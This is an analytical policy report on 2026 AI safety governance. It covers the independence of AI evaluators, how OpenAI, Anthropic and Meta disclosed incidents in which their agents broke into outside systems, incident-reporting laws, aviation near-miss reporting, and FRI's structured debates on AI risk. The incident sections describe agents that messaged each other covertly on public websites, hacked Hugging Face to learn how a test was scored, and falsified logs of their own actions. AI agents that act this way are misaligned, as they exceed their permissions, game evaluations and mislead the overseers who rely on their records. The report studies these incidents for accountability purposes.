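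Company funding is the most familiar threat to independence. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla examined computer science professors at four leading universities. Among those whose funding they could trace, 52 percent had received money directly from large technology companies. The figure was 58 percent among those who had published on ethics or fairness in AI. Working at a university therefore doesn't guarantee financial independence, though the study doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions.

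METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, for example by not owning its shares or receiving its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Other ties between evaluators and AI companies are harder to exclude. One of Anthropic's planned evaluators, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, which announced a partnership in 2025 to bring Claude to large companies. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, and Goodfire declined.

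People also move between the companies and the bodies that check them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and then became head of AI safety at the US institute. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed that institute when it signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, joined Anthropic the following year. They often understand the companies best, and an evaluator who had never trained a large model would be easier to mislead. But someone who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to embarrass it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which can reduce this problem if the periods are long enough.

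Evaluators' dependence on companies for continued access may matter more than either. METR's industry-wide pilot in early 2026 let a company withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its private information. If ten companies joined such a pilot and the three with the worst results left, the report would cover only the other seven, and readers would not know that any had left. An evaluator may also soften a criticism to be invited back, and outsiders could not tell this from honest caution.

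Company staff also face pressure. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, reportedly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now say less to evaluators.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what the investigators examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral source, but the published terms support the criticism.

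### Who else could pay, and who could compel access

The companies' defenders can argue that very little testing would happen without company money or consent, and this argument has some merit. OpenAI voluntarily arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for deception, hacking, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. A company forced to accept hostile evaluators might also write less down.

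The reply is much weaker about money than about consent. METR and the government institutes already test models without being paid by the developers, and evaluation is cheap compared with training. A levy of 0.1 percent on annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million a year. But nobody can read a company's logs without its permission or a legal power.

Pooling the money would at least separate payment from the choice of evaluator. The best evidence that this helps comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and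 had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the funding alone mattered. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive. But most of the design could apply to AI. A fund could assign evaluators, and a second team could repeat some of the tests on the same saved checkpoint. The Frontier Model Forum's companies and several charities have already created a fund of over $10 million for safety research. The fund distributes the money, but the companies still decide who may enter their offices.

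Publicly funded evaluators don't depend on the companies' money, but they face political pressure. A government that wants its own developers to win may not welcome bad news about them, and a new administration can change an institute's priorities or budget.

Required audits don't depend on the company's consent. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Unlike Anthropic, an American bank can't choose its inspectors, send them away or decide which files they may open. It does pay for them, since the regulator of national banks is funded mainly by fees from the banks it supervises. A company can therefore fund serious inspection, provided it doesn't control who receives the money.

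So far the law requires much less. California dropped its audit requirement before passing SB 53. The European code of practice calls on signatories to use independent outside evaluators for models that may pose the gravest risks, but it makes exceptions, including when a company has searched and found nobody qualified. The White House accord includes independent assessments but has no legal force. OpenAI cited those assessments as a reason for its pilot, according to ITPro.

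Audits could also become a formality, with companies buying certificates from the least demanding auditor. Few people can do audits well, as METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI suggests. If a law required a full audit of every frontier developer next year, many of those audits would probably be poor. Legislators could start with rules that need few new auditors, such as a ban on secret withdrawals, a right for staff to talk to evaluators in private and a duty to publish the reason whenever a company ends an evaluation early.

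## How companies disclosed the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers had to explain damage that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had done to other organisations. In the most serious case, OpenAI told the public two days after the alert that led it to the problem, but eight weeks after its staff had seen warning signs.

### What happened, and who spoke first

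| Event | When it happened | Developer's discovery | Notice to those harmed | Public disclosure | First to speak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | The victim |
| Anthropic's models break into three companies | From April | Only afterwards | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent reaches confidential data in Australia's Medicare portal | June | – | Late | By the end of September | – |
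| OpenAI's agents exchange messages on outside websites | – | – | – | By 10 September | Reuters |
| Meta's agents commit a breach | – | – | – | By 10 September | Meta |

Only the first case has a full set of dates. In the second, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left a test environment connected to the internet, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The tests went back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026), so the earliest break-in may have gone undisclosed for three months or more. For much of that time, Anthropic did not know about the break-ins. *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) describes the models as hacking the companies without Anthropic's knowledge.

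The Australian case is the least well documented. Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*, a Turkish news report, says that three members of the US House of Representatives raised it in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, and complained that nobody had given timely notice. The lawmakers asked all five companies for a complete list of their agents' attempts to reach outside systems. The report describes no breach by Google, and receiving the letter doesn't show that Google's agents had attacked anyone.

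### The Hugging Face case from May to August

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July, it announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. It had detected the intrusion earlier that week, at most three days before the announcement. The company published the disclosure without knowing whose model was responsible or whether the attacker had reached customers' data. It also told the police and advised users to replace their access tokens, a useful precaution whoever the attacker was.

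The notice also described a problem that AI companies might not have noticed themselves. Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attacker's commands, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from a criminal. The staff used an open-weight Chinese model instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. Disclosure probably led to that decision, although by then OpenAI had other reasons to help.

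OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to the agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and the companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident. The public notice may have helped them make this connection, though OpenAI would have had reason to call Hugging Face about the credentials without it.

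On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. It credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping them. It also wrote that its security team had found the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert came six days after the attack had ended, and the wording could suggest that OpenAI had noticed the attack while it was going on.

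OpenAI disclosed more in stages. On 28 July it added that the more capable of the two models was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and that agents had used four accounts on four other services. At a security conference on 5 August, its researchers said that agents had been leaving each other messages since May and had caused an internal outage on 4 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. On 26 August, 36 days after its first statement, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages the same day (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)).

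The technical report by OpenAI contains the dates that matter most for judging its speed:

| Starting point | Days until OpenAI told Hugging Face | Days until OpenAI told the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May: a team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | 55 | 56 |
| 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test | 23 | 24 |
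| 5 July: staff find that agents have taken over an internal system | 15 | 16 |
| 11 July: the break-in at Hugging Face begins | 9 | 10 |
| 19 July: the alert that leads to the discovery | 1 | 2 |

After the June alert, the on-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In July they took the damaged system offline, told its supplier, JFrog, about the flaw the next day, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

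The agents were already using strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, and on 26 May they created a repository there. OpenAI could not have warned Hugging Face then about the July attack, which hadn't happened yet, and it says it has no evidence that the May activity was connected with it. If the team that saw the agents break the rules in May had been talking to the people who ran the July response, they might have looked into that activity. Much of this disclosure failure therefore happened inside one company, between teams with no trade secrets to protect from each other.

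### What the outside investigators could see

METR and Redwood's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. The internal prototype accounted for nearly all the rest.

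The investigators also corrected OpenAI's July statement, which had presented the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out a way to produce the answers within hours, but wrongly expected the scoring software to reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's August summary describes the same mistaken belief and adds that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The July statement alone might have led other companies to hide their answer keys better, but the August summary gave them a reason to check their tests for impossible tasks.

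In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries about their own actions, which limits how far the records can be trusted. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators saw no sign that agents had managed to rewrite a record afterwards, but they could not rule it out.

OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days at its offices and about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits and gave them a much broader set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the prototype, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers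 from using.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about the agents' behavior, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded the questions of whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, whether the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had responded. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why staff saw the signs in May and June and carried on, which is the most important question about disclosure. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims, so neither document should be read as confirming the other.

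OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one. The investigators write that they lost nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cuts they mention. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. Evaluators rarely say so in print. OpenAI chose the subject and the dates, but it did not pay the investigators, and they published findings that embarrassed it. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the report, that nobody should call such an investigation independent, therefore goes a little too far.

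Many transcripts were also too long for the investigators to read in full, running to millions of words or word fragments, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Investigators with more time could have read more themselves, and using another company's model would at least have avoided relying on one involved in the attack.

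### Did one disclosure lead to others?

Anthropic announced its three breaches nine days after OpenAI's admission, and Meta reported its own by 10 September, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. This order is weak evidence that OpenAI's news made its competitors search their records, or made them less afraid of being the only company with a scandal. Anthropic had already reported similar cases before its July announcement, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to METR's account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had also recently documented dozens of such incidents across the major companies.

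OpenAI found the four extra accounts during its own review. Anthropic also seems to have found its breaches through an internal search, since the companies it had hacked were unaware of them. In September OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, became public because the victim disclosed it. OpenAI might have taken longer to admit its part if the attack's source had not already been a public mystery.

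Journalists found other cases. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to pass messages to each other. It also named a customer of the cloud company Modal as another victim. OpenAI had mentioned accounts on other services in July without naming the services, so the Modal finding partly added detail to what OpenAI had already disclosed. The wiki is more troubling, because it suggests that OpenAI either missed activity that outsiders could find on public pages or found it and chose not to disclose it.

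Companies look better when they announce incidents they found themselves than when reporters expose them. This comparison can mislead, because a company that searches thoroughly will have more incidents to report than one that does not look. A lack of reports from Google or SpaceXAI would therefore be weak evidence of how their agents behave. A proposal that METR published in July would help with this problem by having AI companies systematically log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

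### What companies changed and what Congress could not find out

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the prototype. It then tightened the limits on its agents' internet access, increased monitoring of their written reasoning and began to centralise its response to incidents. The last change addresses the failure between teams most directly. After the attack spread over a weekend, Hugging Face repaired the flaws in its software and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

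These are the companies' own accounts of their repairs. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of whether its new controls work, because METR and Redwood's agreement excluded those controls. Senator Richard Blumenthal also wrote to OpenAI that steps it appeared to be taking would make it harder to repeat the same kind of investigation (Blumenthal, 2026).

Members of Congress asked for much more than the companies published. On 10 August, 29 House members wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic (Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*). They asked both companies for the logs of the incidents, and asked OpenAI to explain how it monitors agents during tests. Anthropic replied on 24 August and OpenAI a week later. Greg Casar, who led both letters, called the replies insufficient.

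Casar wrote that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions. Casar's follow-up letter lists some of the gaps:

- its rules for when staff must tell the company's leaders, the people affected and the government about an incident
- what it still did not know about each breach
- whether it would go on developing AI that improves itself before it had safeguards against a recurrence

The first of these is the most surprising, because a company can describe its rules for notifying victims without revealing anything about its models. Hugging Face's experience had also just made it urgent to decide who should be told about a breach, and when.

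Accounts of OpenAI's reply differ. Casar complained that the company had not released the logs, while Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that it provided some of them on 31 August. Both could be right if OpenAI gave some logs to lawmakers and published none. Casar did not accept METR and Redwood's visit as a substitute, saying that "six days of supervised access is not public release".

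More requests followed in September. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, including a demand for every case since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. OpenAI's spokesman pointed reporters to the investigation and report the company had already completed (Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026)). That report covers only one incident and some events around it, so it could not answer Hawley's question about other cases. At the start of December, Democrats who were about to take control of Congress planned to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). Unlike individual members writing letters, a committee with subpoena power can compel a company to answer.

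OpenAI's disclosures did at least help lawmakers question its rival Anthropic. Casar added questions to his second letter to Anthropic based on OpenAI's admission that a team had noticed its agents' behavior early.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for those reports.

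| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls | Closely follows California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
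| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | The office publishes yearly reports | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential material |

California's law probably required companies to report at most one of the year's cases. No deaths or injuries are known, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The remaining ground for reporting is deception, which counts only if a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some records during a test of hacking, not deception. But Greenblatt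 writes that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring software, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had nothing to report. If it did have to report the attack, the deadline was 3 August, almost two weeks after the public announcement.

New York's law was not yet in force. Its 72-hour limit, counted from 19 July, would have required a report by 22 July, again after OpenAI had gone public. Its triggers are so similar to California's that it would probably have missed the same cases.

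The European rules fit these incidents better. The code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would have given OpenAI until 25 July, counting from the day it connected its models with the attack, and Anthropic's break-ins might also qualify. Companies could still argue on two grounds that they did not have to report. First, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not specifically mention hacking, so a company could claim that copied code and stolen passwords are not serious harm to property. Second, the Act largely exempts research on models that are not yet on the market, which might exclude the prototype but not GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta has not signed the code, so it must report serious incidents without undue delay but is not bound by the code's timetable. The Medicare portal incident would probably fall outside all three sets of rules, unless European regulators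 decided to pursue a case about Australians' data.

None of the three requires a developer to tell the victim. Data-breach laws generally put the duty to notify people on the organisation that held the data, which is little help if that organisation has not noticed the theft. A rule requiring developers to warn anyone whose systems their agents have broken into, within a day or two of finding out, would have covered all the break-ins in the table. The warnings would reveal hardly anything about how developers build their models.

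The laws' reporting duties also start too late to prevent much. A duty to report the June alert within 72 hours could have warned an official by 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began, but the staff on duty thought the alert was routine and so probably wouldn't have reported it. A more concrete trigger would work better, such as an agent taking control of a system that nobody gave it. OpenAI's staff recognised such a case on 5 July, so with the same 72-hour limit a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in. An official would still have had to understand the report and act on it quickly.

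American proposals were moving towards broader duties by the end of the year. Senator Mark Warner's July bill would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a frontier AI bill to expand incident reporting and, reportedly, to override only weaker state laws. OpenAI asked Congress in September for national rules that include incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

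### What aviation does with near misses

People who want companies to report near misses often point to aviation. On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not heard about the incident.

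The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, took over the reports as a neutral party. Its staff read each report and may telephone the sender for details. They remove names and other identifying facts before adding the report to a public database. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA or the manufacturer.

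Two protections encourage people to report. First, the FAA may not use a report to punish its sender, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Second, if the FAA learns about a violation another way, it can record the violation but will normally waive the fine or suspension. To qualify, the person must have sent a report within ten days, and the violation must have been unintentional, such as straying into the wrong airspace. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, people who were unqualified to fly, or anyone found in violation during the previous five years.

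The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people trust it. It is harder to show that the system has saved lives. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but airlines have also installed collision warnings, improved their training and bought better aircraft, and nobody ran a comparison without the reports. A rise in reports of a particular mistake doesn't prove that the mistake is becoming more common, because people choose what to report. The best argument for the system is that it lets pilots learn from crews at other airlines. TWA's pilots needed to know what the United crew had experienced, and before 1976 there was no dependable way to tell them.

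AI companies have a similar problem, since agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests in the spring. If either company had understood its first case and shared it, the other could have searched its own records months earlier. But several features of aviation would be hard to copy.

The first problem is anonymity. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but a report about a thousand agents in a hacking test would have come from one of perhaps six companies, and rivals could probably guess which. Removing enough detail to prevent this might also remove the lesson. A trusted body could wait until it had similar reports from two or three companies and publish them together, though this would delay publication.

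Airlines have little to lose commercially when a pilot describes a confusing instruction, but a near miss involving an AI agent may give competitors valuable information about what an unreleased model can do. OpenAI limited quotations from its agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property, even in a report it had invited.

Protection from penalties would also be less useful in AI than in aviation. The FAA can offer to waive a punishment because it can already impose one. A developer that breaks no rule when its agents misbehave in a test gains nothing from immunity, so a confidential system would work better alongside firm legal duties than in place of them. Many AI researchers also have reason to fear their employer, not the regulator. In October, for example, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly over how they shared information. An AI version would have to protect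 employees from being fired, which the FAA's waiver does not do.

Aviation's distinction between near misses and accidents is still useful. A pilot can't avoid an accident investigation by filing a report, and NASA passes reports of crimes to the authorities. On the same principle, OpenAI could have reported the June alert in confidence and without penalty. The attack on Hugging Face would have been a serious crime if a person had carried it out, so it would have gone to investigators with a legal right to the logs.

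## Whether structured debate brings experts closer together

Outsiders learned from the disclosures of 2026 what some AI agents had done, but people who accept the same facts can still disagree about how dangerous AI will become. In a structured debate, people who disagree exchange arguments under set rules, and the organisers record their beliefs before and afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies predictions, has run two experiments of this kind that covered AI risk. In both, the participants argued for weeks or months, but their views hardly converged.

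### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. According to Williams, 89 were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events up to about two years ahead, and 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, later in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. FRI offered money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, it also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

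The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median forecasts at the end:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that few participants changed their minds, even the most active ones. The commentary *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to produce a common answer.

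Some participants blamed the format. In comments below the announcement, one recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, whose replies often took more than a week. By then this participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on notes. Another had wanted to hold calls to find the source of disagreements, and doubted that written comments could do this.

### A smaller and closer debate

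FRI's second study, in spring 2023, addressed some of these complaints. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics worked together for about two months, with a moderator. All the concerned participants were experts in the field, while most of the skeptics were superforecasters. They each spent roughly 25 to 100 hours on the project. FRI gave them incentives to represent the other side's view fairly, share their best arguments and look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers could change someone's mind.

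The main question was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent during the study, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Even this small movement may not have been due to persuasion, because FRI had picked people whose estimates were unusually high or low, and people picked for an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again.

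The search for cruxes was more productive. Participants proposed questions that would have an answer by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored each by how much the answer should change people's estimates. In an example from FRI's *adversarial collab* data files, a participant called Eve sees a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. She thinks a deadly cyberattack before 2030 is 15 percent likely, but her estimate of catastrophe would still be 3 percent if it happened, so the question is useless as a crux for her.

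One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that the answer would close about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty. An invented example with two people shows why even a good crux achieves so little:

| | Ann (concerned) | Ben (skeptical) |
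| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that evaluators find the dangerous abilities | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 27% | 0.75% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 17% | 0.05% |

If the evaluators find the abilities, Ben's estimate rises sixfold, but the gap between him and Ann grows from 19.9 to 26.3 points because her estimate rises by more points than his. If they find nothing, both estimates fall and the gap shrinks to 17 points. If the chance of a finding is 20 percent, halfway between their views, the gap should shrink by about one point on average. Good evidence usually moves both people in the same direction, so they can learn a lot from it and still disagree.

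The groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether AI systems will reliably do what their developers intend, while the skeptics' were about AI that seeks power or helps create lethal technologies. Neither group expected to learn much about the risk from AI's near-term economic effects. Frontier developers hold much of the evidence on both groups' cruxes. This is a better argument for publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests than for publishing general scores. The Hugging Face attack is also relevant evidence, though it did not show that AI could survive a determined attempt to shut it down. FRI could ask the same 22 people what they think now and see whether their views have moved as far as they predicted.

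### Why so few minds changed

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. So people who still disagree after sharing their estimates either started from different assumptions or don't regard each other as fully rational.

Different starting assumptions explain much of the gap. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. To get from Ben's 0.12 percent to Ann's 20 percent, a rational person would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, and few arguments are that strong. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high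 ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that general outlook mattered as well as views about AI.

The two groups agreed more than one would expect from their headline forecasts. Both thought AI was very likely to exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90 percent for the skeptics, 88 for the concerned). Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40. This question covered large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, so it differed from the headline question in more than timescale. Still, much of the dispute seems to be about how fast AI could do such damage and how well society would respond.

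Starting assumptions explain the gap between participants' estimates better than they explain why the debate barely changed those estimates. A strong argument should multiply a skeptic's estimate by about the same factor as anyone else's, but the skeptics' median rose by a factor of only 1.2. One likely reason is that participants had already heard most of the arguments. Those who had already taken them into account had no reason to change their minds, and nobody shared a secret test result that would have given them one.

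Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that distant questions also encourage bad habits. Forecasters will probably never find out if they were wrong about 2100, so they can look for evidence that confirms what they already believe without the embarrassment they would risk in a forecast about next year. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. However, people who honestly believe that AI will be safe until it becomes much more capable would be expected to make the same forecasts, so the finding doesn't settle whether distant questions encourage bad habits.

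Distrust was probably one reason the disagreement persisted. Misunderstanding contributed little, since each group in the 2023 study could summarise the other's arguments well. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted to see AI do something dangerous first. One participant in the 2022 tournament suspected that experts overrated the risk, superforecasters underrated it, and strong team identities made both more stubborn. The debate format probably mattered less, because the moderated debate produced almost the same result as the slow written one.

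A more serious problem is who took part. FRI's call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on existential risk. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, but only 19 percent of the superforecasters did, and the experts who stayed may have been those with the strongest views. The 2023 study chose its participants because they disagreed. Both results therefore concern people who had already made up their minds, and legislators or ordinary citizens without settled views may be easier to persuade.

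The disagreement may be smaller than it looks from the numbers. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the format probably affected them much less, but nobody had measured this when FRI announced the results.

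CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* objects to using single probabilities for AI risk because they combine chance and ignorance. Its example is a die on which one side is known to have a star and four sides could have one. Someone asked for the chance of rolling a star could reasonably answer 1/6 or 4/6, depending on whether they thought the question was about what they know or what is possible. Ann and Ben may also be answering different questions. If each gave a range instead, from what the evidence supports to what it can't exclude, the two ranges might overlap.

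### Who was closer to the truth

A debate that changes no minds can still show whom to trust, once some of the questions have answers. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the outcomes that actually occurred in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
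| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts did so by less. After the Olympiad result, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should have trusted the experts nearly four times as much as the other group. The ratios for all four outcomes shouldn't be multiplied together, which would give about 65, because the same improvement in language models caused all four.

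Across all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, partly because superforecasters did better on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts forecast faster change in both AI and climate technology, and only AI changed quickly. They may have understood AI better, or they may just have been more optimistic about technology.

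Accuracy on these short-term questions also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the danger by 2100. A person can correctly predict that AI will soon win a mathematics medal without knowing whether it will eventually cause deaths.

Pooling the forecasts helped much more than arguing did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it still did not beat extending the existing trend. Pooling also works without anyone changing their mind. But it is much less useful when a group splits into two camps, because the median can depend on who was invited. If FRI had invited one more skeptic or one more concerned expert to the 2023 study, the median of the 23 estimates would have come from that person's camp.

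FRI now also runs a survey, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), that asks experts, superforecasters and the public each month what AI will do. It measures their opinions without trying to change them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts: 57 who worked in industry, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 who worked at think tanks.

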